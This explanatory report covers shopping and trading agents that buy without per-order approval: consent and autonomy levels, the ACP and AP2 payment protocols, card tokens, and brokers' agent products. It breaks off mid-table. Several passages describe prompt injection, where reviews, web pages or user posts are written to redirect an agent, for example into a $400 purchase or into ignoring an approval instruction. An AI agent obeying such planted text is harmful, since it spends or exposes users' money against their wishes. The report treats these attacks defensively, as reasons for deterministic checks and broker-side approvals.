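# Algorithms that buy goods and trade stocks without human approval: how far they have come and who oversees them

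## What does it mean for an algorithm to act without human consent?

Software can buy household goods, book services and trade stocks without a person confirming each order. This is called agentic commerce in retail, and in finance it is part of the older and much larger field of algorithmic trading. Some of this software is very simple, such as the counter in a water pitcher that orders a new filter. Some of it consists of AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a user's goal. A shopping agent is an AI agent that selects goods or services and can place and pay for the order. A trading agent decides on and places orders for stocks or other financial assets.

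People often say that such systems act "without human consent". The phrase runs together three situations that differ in who agreed to what.

### Who agreed to what

When an algorithm acts without human approval, somebody has usually consented in advance. The Brita Infinity pitcher, which Amazon (2016) announced with the filter maker Brita, connects to the home's Wi-Fi and measures the water that passes through its filter. The owner registers it once and links an Amazon account. The pitcher then orders a new filter whenever the old one nears its capacity of roughly 40 gallons. Nobody approves the individual orders, which cost about $6 each according to Engadget's *Brita's smart water pitcher orders its filters from Amazon* (2016), but the owner has agreed to all of them in advance and can manage them online at any time. This is a standing authorisation, a single permission for a whole class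 of future orders. The alternative is per-order approval, where a person confirms each order before the software places it.

An order can fall outside the authorisation by breaking a stated limit or by defeating the purpose of the permission. Suppose a household lets a program buy water filters for up to $10. If the program buys a $40 pack, it breaks the limit. If it spends $6 on a filter that does not fit the pitcher, it stays within every stated limit, but the household gets a filter it cannot use. The $40 pack is far easier to catch, because any computer can compare two prices, but working out what the household meant takes judgement.

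Other orders have no authorisation at all, as when a thief's program spends money from a stolen card, or an assistant that a user asked only to compare prices checks out. It can be unclear whether a program exceeded its permission or never had any. Someone who types "get me a cheap flight to Lisbon", for example, may want a ticket or a list of fares.

A standing authorisation can also be very broad. The law article *Algorithmic Consumers* (Gal and Elkin-Koren, 2017) describes an art project in St. Gallen, Switzerland, in which artists gave a program $100 a week to spend on anonymous online black markets, without knowing in advance what it would buy. The purchases included ten ecstasy pills, a fake Louis Vuitton handbag and 200 cigarettes, and the authorities seized the exhibits after the show closed. The artists had agreed to more or less anything within the budget, so the pills were arguably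 within the authorisation even though they were illegal. Whether someone consented to a purchase is a separate question from whether it was lawful and from who must pay if it goes wrong.

Payment companies have begun to build software that distinguishes advance permission from final approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy or pay. An open mandate records the user's limits, while a closed mandate ties the approval to one final checkout and payment, according to *How does agentic commerce work*, a guide from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent standards.

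### How much the person still does

How closely a person oversees each order is separate from what that person permitted. Four levels of oversight cover most cases, and the same two purchases can be made at any of them.

| What the system does | A replacement water filter | Ten shares in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | The owner gets a notice that the filter is nearly used up, and orders one | The investor gets an alert that the price has dropped to $10, and enters an order |
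| Prepares, and the person approves | The software finds a filter that fits and fills the basket; the owner presses "buy" | The app fills in an order for ten shares at $10; the investor taps to confirm |
| Acts and reports | The pitcher orders the filter, and the owner gets an email | An order waiting at the broker goes through when the price reaches $10, and the investor gets a notice |
| Acts unseen | The owner learns of the order from the parcel or the card statement | A fund's program buys the shares in one of many small orders that day, and nobody looks at that one |

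An algorithm that reports its actions and one that acts unseen both rely on a standing authorisation. The person has permitted the same thing in both cases, but what they learn afterwards differs.

Older systems fit the scale fairly well. Between 2000 and 2002 the MIT Media Lab built two applications, Impulse and MARI, in which a shopper set preferences for price, warranty or a maker's reputation. The software then negotiated with sellers, but Gal and Elkin-Koren note that a deal went through only when the buyer confirmed it. The Brita pitcher is one step further along the scale, since Amazon's reordering service emailed customers when an order was placed, according to Amazon's *Dash Replenishment Management and Reorders*, a 2019 guide for device makers.

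A single product can also operate at different points on the scale. Amazon's documentation, last updated in September 2026, describes a printer that reports its ink level to Alexa, the company's voice assistant. Alexa then either notifies the customer or reorders the cartridge, depending on what the customer has set up.

That example fits the main claim of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, that developers choose an agent's autonomy and that it does not simply follow from capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. By this definition, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. The pitcher, like the calculator program, has limited capability but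 a lot of autonomy.

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck or needs sign-off for something consequential, while an observer can only read the logs and use an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea machines remotely. The five roles suit long tasks that require a lot of planning. A single order involves little of that planning, so the main questions are whether anyone confirms the order and whether anyone is told about it.

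A system that requires approval for each order can in practice be one step more autonomous, because users may approve orders without checking them. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", where a disengaged user approves whatever comes up. Gal and Elkin-Koren had made a similar point about software that only searches. The more reliable its results are, the more reason people have to accept them unchecked, and once they do, the software is in effect making the purchase.

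Financial regulators define algorithmic trading mainly by how an order's terms are set, so the label reveals little about whether a human consented to the trade. The FCA's *algorithmic trading* definition, from the handbook of Britain's financial regulator, covers trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines parameters of an order such as its timing, price or quantity, with "limited or no human intervention". Software that only routes orders to a trading venue does not count. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing in February on how to supervise algorithmic trading. As Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) interprets it, a trade stays algorithmic even if a human intervenes, provided an algorithm determined any parameter for a purpose other than routing or post-trade processing. On that reading, a trader could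 approve every order by hand and still be doing algorithmic trading under EU law.

### Fixed rules, learning systems and AI agents

The pitcher follows a fixed rule and orders a filter at about 40 gallons. It does not test the filter or look for a cheaper one. The stock market's nearest equivalent is the stop order, also called a stop-loss order. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, explains it for ordinary investors in *Understanding Order Types*. The investor picks a trigger price. When the stock reaches it, the stop order becomes a market order, which trades at the best price then available. That price may be well away from the trigger.

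A trailing stop order is slightly more complex because its trigger rises with the stock price. Suppose an investor buys a stock at $20, it rises to $22, and the investor sets a trailing stop $1 below the market price. The trigger starts at $21. If the stock climbs to $24, the trigger rises to $23 and stays there when the price turns down. If the price falls to $23, the order triggers a sale at the market price, which may differ from $23. The trigger moves only by a rule the investor agreed to in advance.

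Systems that learn from data adjust their own decision rules. In Gal and Elkin-Koren's example, an algorithm concludes from a consumer's past purchases that she likes what her close friends buy, and from then on gives her friends' purchases more weight. A system can learn from data without acting on its own. Farecast, which analysed fifty billion past fares to predict changes in air fares with over 70% accuracy, only advised its users. But when a learning system does place orders, the rule it follows may have changed since its owner authorised it.

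Recent AI agents run on language models, which learn to read and write ordinary language from very large amounts of text. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) credits that ability with enabling new forms of autonomy. *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, finds no universally accepted definition of an AI agent and cites an OECD report that collected around ten.

The failure of a simpler program helps show what such an agent adds. In 2020 Marek Kowalkiewicz, a professor at QUT, an Australian university, wanted cotton face masks that the clothing company Bonds had sold out of. Kowalkiewicz used a program that checked the product page every five minutes and analysed the picture for the "sold out" message. When Bonds restocked, Kowalkiewicz had eight masks in the cart within five minutes. But Bonds had also added a page selling the masks in packs of three. The program didn't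 check that page, so Kowalkiewicz missed a saving of about $20.

A shopping agent with the same errand could search the rest of the shop, read the new page, work out the price per mask and change its plan, even if nobody had foreseen the three-pack. The same goes for stocks. A stop order reacts only to the price, so an investor cannot tell it to sell if there is bad news about the company's debts but to hold if the whole market is falling. A trading agent can accept that instruction in those words, read the news and the accounts, compare the stock with the market, and then choose whether to trade, how much and when, though it may do these things badly.

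This flexibility makes it harder to tell which orders a person has authorised. The pitcher's owner can list every order the pitcher might place, because there is only one, but the investor who wrote that sentence about bad news cannot list every trade that would fit it. A delayed loan payment, or even a rumour of one, might or might not count as bad news about debts. Whether an order fell outside a fixed rule can mostly be checked, but whether an AI agent's order fell outside its instructions depends on how they are interpreted, and the software has usually interpreted them before anyone else sees the order.

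Developers expect permissions to get even vaguer. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, described five levels of agentic commerce in their annual letter of February 2026, Payments Dive reported. At the second level, the buyer describes a situation instead of listing product attributes. At the fifth, the buyer makes no request, and the agent orders a child's school supplies based on the calendar and past budgets.

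### From the exchange to the kitchen

Stock exchanges met most of these problems decades before shops did. In the crash of 1987, traders following computer-generated strategies caused problems, and failures in the exchanges' own systems made those problems worse, according to *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by roughly 1,000 points within the day. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* says the official report attributed the crash to an algorithm selling futures (contracts to trade at a later date). The report warned that automating a large sale can set off extreme price movements, especially if the algorithm "does not take prices into account". According to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, the findings were that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very fast, did not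 cause the crash but may have made it worse.

An algorithm that ignores prices is following its instructions if those instructions leave prices out. A standing authorisation can be valid and still produce results its author never considered. Traders continued to use algorithms on exchanges despite this risk. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types may worsen periods of stress.

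Household devices came later and did much less. In 2015 Samsung and IBM unveiled a washing machine that could order and pay for its own detergent, then notify its owner by smartphone. A Brita pitcher that could order its own filters followed in 2016. Amazon's Dash Buttons, which reordered a product when pressed, stopped working on 31 August 2019, but the company's automatic reordering service continues under the name Smart Reorders.

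The automatic service can miss an order when a device loses its connection. Some devices report only when someone uses them, as a coffee machine does when it brews a cup. Amazon's documentation explains that if the connection breaks, the lack of reports looks exactly the same as when a customer has gone away for the week. A missed order is harder to notice than a wrong one, because the wrong one is delivered. Amazon recommends that makers of such devices watch for long gaps between reports.

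### What changes when software chooses

The Institute for the Future, a forecasting group, called the pitcher a "seemingly trivial innovation that points to a profound shift". Its *Machines as the New Consumer Class* presented a fictional scenario in which sellers advertise to shopping software instead of people, and scammers soon follow. Gal and Elkin-Koren developed much the same idea into an argument.

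A purchase can be divided into four stages: collecting data about needs and offers, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the transaction. Price-comparison sites have long helped with the early stages but left the decision to the buyer. Once software handles all four, the consumer chooses an algorithm that then chooses the product, and so is "always one step removed from the consumption decision".

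An algorithm can compare far more offers than a person has time for, read contract terms that people skip, and avoid impulse purchases. The drawbacks are harder to see. An algorithm that learns from past purchases tends to repeat them, and a buyer who never sees the rejected options cannot tell whether one of them was better. The company that supplies the algorithm may also steer its choices for its own profit.

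Gal and Elkin-Koren accept that choosing an algorithm is itself an exercise of autonomy, and that a good one would let its user step in at any stage, but they doubt that either helps much in practice. The algorithm's workings may be opaque. Even where they are not, Gal and Elkin-Koren expect most people to accept its choices by default, as they accept online contracts without reading them. This is a plausible prediction about behaviour rather than a finding.

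On this account, if packaging no longer sways the buyer, sellers will spend less on it and more on information that software can read. They will also compete on contract terms, because algorithms will read them. Gal and Elkin-Koren expect sellers to look for the algorithms' blind spots, starting a race in which each side searches for the other's weaknesses while repairing its own.

The article's weakest premise today is that algorithms are largely unaffected by the colour of a package or the placing of a product, because a designer can leave such things out of the decision. That holds for a program that compares prices in a table. A footnote makes an exception for algorithms that rely on data created by people with those same biases. The exception could seem minor in 2017, but it may well be the normal case for today's shopping agents, because language models learn from text that people wrote.

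## How does a shopping agent turn an instruction into a paid order?

A shopping agent works out what the user wants, searches shops, picks products, fills a basket and pays. The user either confirms the finished order or approves limits beforehand and lets the agent buy within them. The main protocols for agent purchases focus on the last part of this sequence, where an ordinary program can check an order against a limit before payment.

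A small grocery order shows the difficulties. Robinhood, a US brokerage, launched a credit card for AI agents in May 2026, and one of its sample instructions was to buy the ingredients for a custom cake without spending more than $50 (Robinhood, 2026). Suppose an agent given this instruction finds everything for $47, but delivery brings the total to $54.

### One order, step by step

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where a person may step in |
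|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Ingredients for a cake, no more than $50" | A shopping list, a spending limit and an address | To say which cake, and whether the $50 includes delivery |
| Search | The shopping list | Products, prices and stock at one or more shops | Rarely |
| Choice | The products that match | One brand and size for each ingredient | When nothing matches well |
| Basket | Product codes, quantities and the address | Delivery options, tax and a total of $54 | To pick a delivery option |
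| Payment | The total and a means of payment | An approval or a refusal | To approve the order, or to pass a bank's identity check |
| Confirmation | The shop's acceptance | An order number and a receipt | To read the notice, if there is one |
| Return | The order number and the problem | A refund or a replacement | To decide whether to send the goods back |

The agent makes most of its judgements in the first three steps, before any payment company is involved. If the instruction is to buy ingredients for a cake, the agent has to choose a recipe, work out the quantities and guess whether the household already has sugar. If it buys self-raising flour for a recipe that needs plain flour, the order can still pass every later check on price, shop and card.

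The full price of an order appears late in the purchase. According to OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops that sell through ChatGPT, the shop returns delivery options and tax once it has a valid address, and recalculates the total whenever the delivery option changes. pkg.go.dev's *acpcart* (2026), the documentation for a software package that handles agents' baskets, describes totals as estimates until checkout. If an agent with a $50 limit checks only the initial estimate of $47, and delivery and tax raise the total to $54, it will overspend by $4.

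After payment, the agent mostly relays updates about the order. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* lists automatic updates on order confirmation, shipping, delivery and refunds. The shop remains the seller, so returns go to the shop. A person still has to pack the parcel, though an agent may be able to fill in the return form.

### Shop pages and checkout interfaces

An agent can reach the checkout by using the shop's website as a customer would. It opens the site in a browser, reads the page or a screenshot of it, and clicks and types. This works even at shops that haven't prepared for agents, although some shops try to block them.

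Because shops design these pages for people, an agent can mistake a price per kilo for the price of the bag, or miss a box that the shop has already ticked. If the page freezes after the agent presses "pay", the agent has to check whether the order went through before trying again, or it may place the order twice. Pages also contain text from strangers, such as product reviews. Someone can write such text to change what the agent does, which is called prompt injection.

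The other route is a checkout interface, a set of commands that a shop offers to other programs. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Getting started for Sellers* shows an agent sending product codes, quantities, the buyer's name and an address. The shop's computer works out the item totals, delivery options and taxes. It returns the whole basket after every change, so the agent never has to find the total on a web page.

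Failures are also clearer. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* lists tests for shops to pass before they go live, including one for returning separate error codes for out-of-stock items and declined payments. The agent attaches a key to each request. If the connection drops and the agent resends the request with the same key, the shop returns the original result instead of creating another order.

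These commands work only at shops that have built the interface, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol lets merchants decide which agents they accept. The interface also doesn't improve the agent's choice of product. If the agent picks the wrong flour, it will send the shop the code for that flour.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

The best-known checkout interface is the Agentic Commerce Protocol, or ACP, which OpenAI and Stripe developed for purchases inside ChatGPT. Stripe now also credits Meta as one of its builders. In an ACP purchase, the agent can create, update, complete or cancel a checkout session, which records the items, delivery details and payment.

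The payment company Worldline describes a sequence in which the shop calculates shipping and taxes before the consumer confirms the details, so the cake buyer would see $54, not $47. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the session completes once the customer clicks "Buy", so the customer approves each order.

ACP then lets the shop collect the money without receiving the card number. OpenAI sends a payment request to the shop's payment processor, the company that handles its card payments. The processor returns a token that stands in for the card details, and OpenAI passes it to the shop. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* restricts each token to a single use, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The sample request in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* also names one merchant and one checkout session, so a thief who copied the token could not use it at another shop.

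OpenAI's *Key concepts* explains that OpenAI sets the token's maximum amount according to what the user has selected to buy. The amount doesn't depend on what the user first typed. If the cake buyer set a limit of $50 but clicks "Buy" at $54, OpenAI can request a token for $54, and the sample request has no field for the original limit. The token stops the shop from charging more than the buyer agreed to, but only the buyer can stop the agent from going over the original limit, by reading the total.

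The latest version of ACP is dated 17 April 2026 and was still current on 17 November, according to *ACP*, a tracking page from Lumar, a company that checks websites. OpenAI discontinued ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, the first service to use ACP, in March 2026. By July, OpenAI was recommending that most developers send buyers from ChatGPT to the shop's own checkout, while it tested payment inside ChatGPT with a few marketplaces. Under the recommended approach, the AI helps with the search and the customer pays on the shop's page much as before.

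### Mandates for purchases in the user's absence

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also covers purchases that the user is not there to confirm. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets near the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they become available. Somebody other than the agent needs to be able to check that the user agreed to such a purchase.

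AP2's signed mandates make that check possible. A digital signature lets anyone with the right public key check who signed a record and whether it has changed since. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop, while the payment mandate covers how much it may pay and goes to the payment companies. Both start open, containing only the user's limits, and are later closed by tying them to one particular basket.

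If the user is going to be absent, the purchase runs as follows:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants it to buy, and the user confirms it.
2. The agent drafts the two open mandates. A separate approval screen shows them to the user, who proves their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs.
3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the items and the price.
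4. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details, which AP2 calls the credential provider, tests the payment against the limits. If it passes, the company issues a payment token.
6. The shop tests the basket against the checkout mandate and starts the payment. Its processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
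7. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the checks to be run by deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input, and not by an AI model. It also forbids the use of a language model in the approval screen. The design treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. A malicious product review could cause the agent to request a $400 purchase, but the credential provider's program would still enforce a $50 limit.

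AP2 defines limits on products, quantities and shops for the checkout mandate, but not on price. The payment mandate can set a range for the final amount, a list of permitted payees, a particular card and a window of dates. For repeat purchases, it can also set a total budget and how often the agent may buy. One example in the documentation permits the agent to buy a single pair of gold sneakers from one shop for up to $200 within one hour. The agent buys them for $199.

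This system works better for buying sneakers than for buying the ingredients for a cake. The checkout mandate identifies products by their codes, so a user who wants a cake must sign for particular packets of flour and butter, perhaps with a few permitted alternatives. The basket must then match the list exactly, which stops a shop from adding a box of candles but also stops the agent from leaving out the butter when every permitted brand has sold out. The agent also cannot buy the flour at one shop and the eggs at another under the same list, because version 0.2 does not let it split a checkout mandate between baskets. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet the request may bring the user back to confirm, but then the purchase no longer happens in the user's absence.

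The agent drafts the mandate, so the mandate records the agent's interpretation of the task. AP2 does not specify how the agent arrives at that interpretation. The user's review in the second step is the main protection against a misunderstanding, but it may be weak if people approve a list of twelve product codes without checking it.

The signature may also not be the user's. AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key instead, and the same company may run the approval screen. The shop then has only the company's statement that the user agreed. That statement is useful evidence in a dispute, because the company cannot easily deny having made it, but it is weaker than a signature that only the user could have made.

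AP2 is also unfinished. The roadmap for its first version listed only purchases with the user present, while version 0.2 has detailed rules for when the user is absent. In April 2026, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for login standards, whose working groups are still developing it. As of late July, Lumar knew of no outside company verified to be using AP2 in live sales. The documentation is still inconsistent, because it defines the price ceiling as a whole number of cents, so that $50 is 5000, but gives 100.50 in one example.

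### The card networks' agent tokens

Visa and Mastercard run the networks that connect shops with the banks that issue cards. A network can replace a card number with a network token, a substitute number that the network can restrict or cancel without affecting the card. An agent token is a network token for purchases by an AI agent.

Agent tokens can work with ACP and AP2. An ACP payment request can contain a network token instead of a card number, and OpenAI converts eligible cards to such tokens. Under AP2, the credential provider may show the payment mandate to the card network and get back a token restricted to that purchase. The shop can also mark the payment so the bank knows an agent was involved.

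The bank may still not know what the customer asked for. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange that information. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is therefore developing a service where these companies could register what a consumer authorised and look it up before, during or after a payment. It may also develop ways to identify agents and mark payments that involve them. In the cake example, the bank could then see both the $54 charge and the $50 limit, if someone had registered the limit correctly.

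EMVCo's service was still a proposal in October 2026, and the companies involved already had their own systems. Mastercard's developer guide, *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, describes Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, the networks' agent payment systems and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (a checkout interface that works with AP2) as "now live or in advanced standardization". It advises shops to get simpler integrations working first. In September, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported that the three companies were trying to make their protocols work together. Until they succeed, a shop that wants to accept every agent may have to support several systems that do much the same job.

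### Robinhood's Agentic Credit Card

Robinhood's virtual card works without the shop's cooperation. It has its own card number, linked to the customer's Robinhood Gold credit card, and the customer can delete it at any time. It is a type of dedicated account, meaning a separate account or card that limits the money an agent can reach.

Customers connect their own agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI models to outside services. According to Robinhood's help page, *Agentic Credit Card*, the agent can then fetch the virtual card's number and view its settings and past transactions. Robinhood's software does not search for products or operate shops, so the agent has to reach the checkout itself and enter the number there as a person would.

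If the customer turns approvals on, Robinhood notifies them before each purchase and waits for them to approve it. If they turn approvals off, they must set a monthly limit, and the agent can spend up to that limit without asking. The customer can also ask for an alert when a purchase exceeds a chosen amount (Fortune, 2026). The alert does not hold up the order, but it gives the customer a chance to complain or delete the card.

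Customers will probably care which of these settings applies. In a PYMNTS survey, 56% of consumers said they would let an AI agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

Robinhood's card is simpler than ACP or AP2 but less secure. ACP keeps the card number from the shop, and an AP2 token can be limited to one purchase. Robinhood's agent types a working card number into web pages, so a fake shop that fools the agent could steal it. If approvals are off, the thief could then spend what remains of the monthly limit. The customer's main card would be safe because the agent never sees its number.

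Robinhood promised in its launch announcement that its support staff could compare what a customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did. It is unclear how staff would see the request, because the customer types it into another company's software and the functions listed on the help page cover only the card's details, settings and history. Under the terms on the same page, the customer is responsible for the agent's purchases, though whether such terms settle who is responsible is a legal question.

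### What happens to the $54 cake

The same order goes through under some of these controls and fails under others.

| Control | What it compares | What happens at $54 |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood card with $200 left this month | The charge with the rest of the monthly limit | The payment goes through |
| Robinhood card with $50 left this month | The charge with the rest of the monthly limit | The limit blocks the payment |
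| Robinhood card with approvals on | Whatever the customer thinks of the purchase | The customer decides |
| ACP token | The charge with the total the buyer accepted | The payment goes through if the buyer clicked "Buy" at $54 |
| AP2 payment mandate with a $50 ceiling | The final amount with the ceiling | The credential provider refuses |
| The agent's own reading | The total, or only the goods, with $50 | It depends on the reading |

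Robinhood's monthly limit works much better as a cap on the total damage from an agent that makes mistakes than as a way to enforce "no more than $50" on one order. A $50 limit would block this $54 cake, but a successful $47 order would leave only $3 for the rest of the month. A limit high enough for ordinary shopping would let the $54 order through.

The AP2 mandate enforces a limit on a single order. The credential provider compares 5400 cents with 5000 and returns an error instead of a payment token. The shop's own check would not have caught this, because the basket contains the right ingredients and the shop's mandate contains no price. However, the refusal depends on the limit the agent wrote into the mandate. If the agent took "$50" to mean the goods alone, it might have added $10 for delivery and set the limit at $60. A user who signed that mandate without reading it would have authorised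 the $54 order, and every program in the chain would correctly let it through.

"Ingredients for a cake, no more than $50" can reasonably be read as a limit on the ingredients alone, which cost $47, or on the order total. Robinhood's wording, "without spending more than $50", more clearly refers to the total. When the wording is ambiguous, it is safer to apply the limit to the total, because users have less reason to complain if an order costs less than they expected than if it costs more.

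An agent that reads the limit this way could look for free collection, try another shop, or swap some ingredients for cheaper ones until the goods cost $43. Under a signed mandate, it can make only the swaps that the user has already permitted, and anything else needs a new signature. It could also ask the user whether $54 is all right. A user who needs the cake that afternoon may care much less about the extra $4 than about getting the question in time to answer it.

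## How does a trading agent place orders without asking?

A trading agent needs an account to trade in, an instruction that covers future orders, and a trigger to start it. An AI model then decides what to buy or sell, and the broker's ordinary systems handle the order much like one the customer typed into the app. Brokers differ mainly in when they require the customer's approval. Some ask before every order, some ask once for a whole strategy, and others let the customer's instructions to the agent determine whether approval is needed.

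### One order, from quote to fill

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page for customers who connect an AI agent to their brokerage account, suggests telling the agent to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2% or more in a day. If the stock closed yesterday at $50, a fall to $49 today would meet that condition.

A language model does nothing between requests, so the agent starts only when the customer types a message or a timer begins a run. It then reads the account and the market, using commands listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. One returns the portfolio's value and the money available to spend, and another returns live prices and the previous close for up to 20 stocks. At $48.90 the stock is down 2.2%, which meets the condition.

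Next the agent decides whether to trade. In this example that is mostly arithmetic, but the instruction is still ambiguous. If the agent buys at $48.90, and the price recovers to $49.50 and then drops to $48.80, that could be a second fall or part of the first. The agent can look up its earlier orders, but it still has to decide whether "every time" includes this drop. Another suggestion on the help page is to have the agent read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. This leaves much more to the agent, which picks the companies and the amounts.

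To size the order, the agent divides $100 by the share price of $48.90 and gets about 2.04 shares. It can check whether Robinhood offers fractional shares of that stock. If not, it can buy two shares for $97.80.

The agent can then simulate the order and get warnings back. Placing the order is a separate command, which the agent can give despite a warning. But before an order reaches the market, it must pass pre-trade checks, automatic tests that block any order that breaks a limit. Brokers typically check whether the account has enough money and whether the stock is open for trading.

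An accepted order may still not trade. A market order in a busy stock usually fills almost at once, but a limit order, which sets the worst price the customer will accept, can wait for hours or fill only in part. The agent has to check the order's status. Otherwise it may place the same order twice, as a shopping agent may when a checkout page freezes. After a buy order fills, the account holds less cash and more stock, and the agent uses the new balances in its next decision.

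Only the view and the size of the order call for an AI model. Ordinary programs can do everything else.

### Robinhood's agents from May to November

Robinhood opened its trading system to outside agents on 27 May 2026, in a beta that covered only stocks. The customer adds Robinhood's MCP address to Claude, ChatGPT or another AI application, signs in, and opens a dedicated account. The agent can trade only with the money in that account, but it can read the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, which exposes that information to the company that runs the agent.

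Most of the other controls in May worked after the trade. Robinhood sent a notification each time the agent traded, showed its activity and profits in a live feed, and let the customer disconnect it with one tap. Agents would also preview orders "when appropriate", so some trades might happen without a preview. Robinhood stated more directly in its help pages that an agent could trade without confirmation if the customer had told it to act without asking.

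Under this arrangement, the customer's request to approve trades is just an instruction in the conversation with the agent. The model may misread or lose track of it, or a malicious web page may override it. Some AI applications add their own check before an agent uses an outside service, but users can often turn it off. A check at the broker is stronger because it applies whatever the agent does.

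On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside the app by naming the agent, opening a dedicated account and choosing an AI model. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but they can change this setting at any time. The announcement also described Loops, standing instructions that an agent repeats around the clock, such as checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold.

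Accounts of the launch differ on how much of this was ready. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) reported that all of Robinhood's customers would get the agents that week, and described Loops as something the agents could do. Robinhood itself announced both as "coming soon". At the end of October, Robinhood was inviting customers to set up an agent in the app, with approvals on by default, but its product page still listed continuous and scheduled trading as "Coming soon".

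At that point, an in-app agent asked before each trade unless the customer had turned off approvals, and it could not yet run on a schedule. Outside agents had more freedom because their owners could set up their own timers to run them. Finder, a comparison site that earns money from some of the firms it lists, reported in November that Robinhood was still rolling out trade approvals to customers with outside agents. By then those agents could also trade options and crypto.

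Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* shows how continuous trading might work. This undated contract covered employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, so the terms for customers may differ. Employees could create automations that ran as often as every minute or in response to market conditions, and each run could place several trades. The US stock market is normally open for 390 minutes a day, so one automation could run 390 times before the close. With approvals off, it could keep trading until the employee paused or deleted it. Robinhood was still building the approvals setting and warned the testers not to rely on it.

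Switching the agent off stops new orders, but under the employees' agreement it does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. Suppose an agent places a limit order to buy at $45 while the stock trades at $48, and the owner then switches the agent off. If the order is still open when the price falls to $45 a week later, the owner still buys the stock. To stop completely, the owner must also cancel any open orders and decide what to do with the shares the agent has already bought.

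### Public, Webull, eToro and Coinbase

Public, another US brokerage, asks for approval once, before a strategy starts. Public (2026) explains in a guide to its agents that when a customer types a vague request like "Buy the dip on tech stocks", the AI asks which stocks, how large a fall, which account, how much money and when. It turns the answers into a workflow of conditions and actions, which trades by itself once the customer has approved all of it. The customer can read a log of what the workflow checked and did, and can edit, pause or end it.

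This resembles a stop order with more conditions, and the customer can inspect the rule before any money moves. At the launch, Public promised that an agent "only ever does what you tell it to do", according to FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*. That is believable for a rule with a price and an amount, but less so for another sample prompt in Public's guide, which asks for $2,000 in protective options when a measure of market volatility passes 25 and leaves the complexity to the AI. Whether the promise holds there depends on how much detail the workflow specifies before the customer approves it.

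An agent that connects to the MCP service Webull hosts cannot place an order itself. It can only create an "instruction", and the customer must confirm each one in Webull's own app or desktop program. If a prompt injection manipulates the agent, the customer still sees the proposed order outside the chat. This protection is useful because the service also lets agents read other users' posts, which could contain prompt injections. The agent can also publish posts under the customer's name, and Webull's list of commands mentions in-app confirmation only for orders.

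Customers can also run Webull's connection software on their own computers. By default, this version limits each order to $10,000 and 1,000 units, and customers can restrict the agent to certain stocks or turn off trading altogether. The package's page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, lists the same defaults for Webull's US service. Because the limits are settings on the customer's machine, an agent with permission to edit files there might be able to raise them. Webull has no dedicated account for agents, according to Finder's *Best Agentic Trading Platforms for 2026*, so a customer who confirms orders carelessly has less protection.

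eToro relies on a separate portfolio. Customers can start one with $200 and get a digital key tied to that portfolio, as eToro's *For the First Time, You Can Let Your AI Agent Trade* explains. They can give the key to an AI agent or to a simple script. One tester's agent follows the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US stock prices to swing. It moves to defensive investments when the index rises above 25 and returns to stocks when it falls below 20, all without supervision in a $1,000 portfolio. The gap between the two numbers stops the agent from selling and buying back whenever the index wobbles around a single threshold.

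A key can also carry narrower permissions. The sample in eToro's *AI-managed portfolios with token delegation* lets an agent read the portfolio and trade in "demo" mode, presumably with practice money. eToro customers can also use their own money to copy an agent that someone else built, according to Bacudo (2026), in *eToro launches AI app Tori in major investing redesign*.

Roberts reports that Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase let users connect their own agents through MCP. Finder, however, lists Public as closed to outside agents.

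| Service | When the customer approves | What money the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agent | Before each trade if approvals are available and on; otherwise it depends on the instructions to the agent | A dedicated account |
| Robinhood, in-app agent | Before each trade, unless the customer turns approvals off | A dedicated account |
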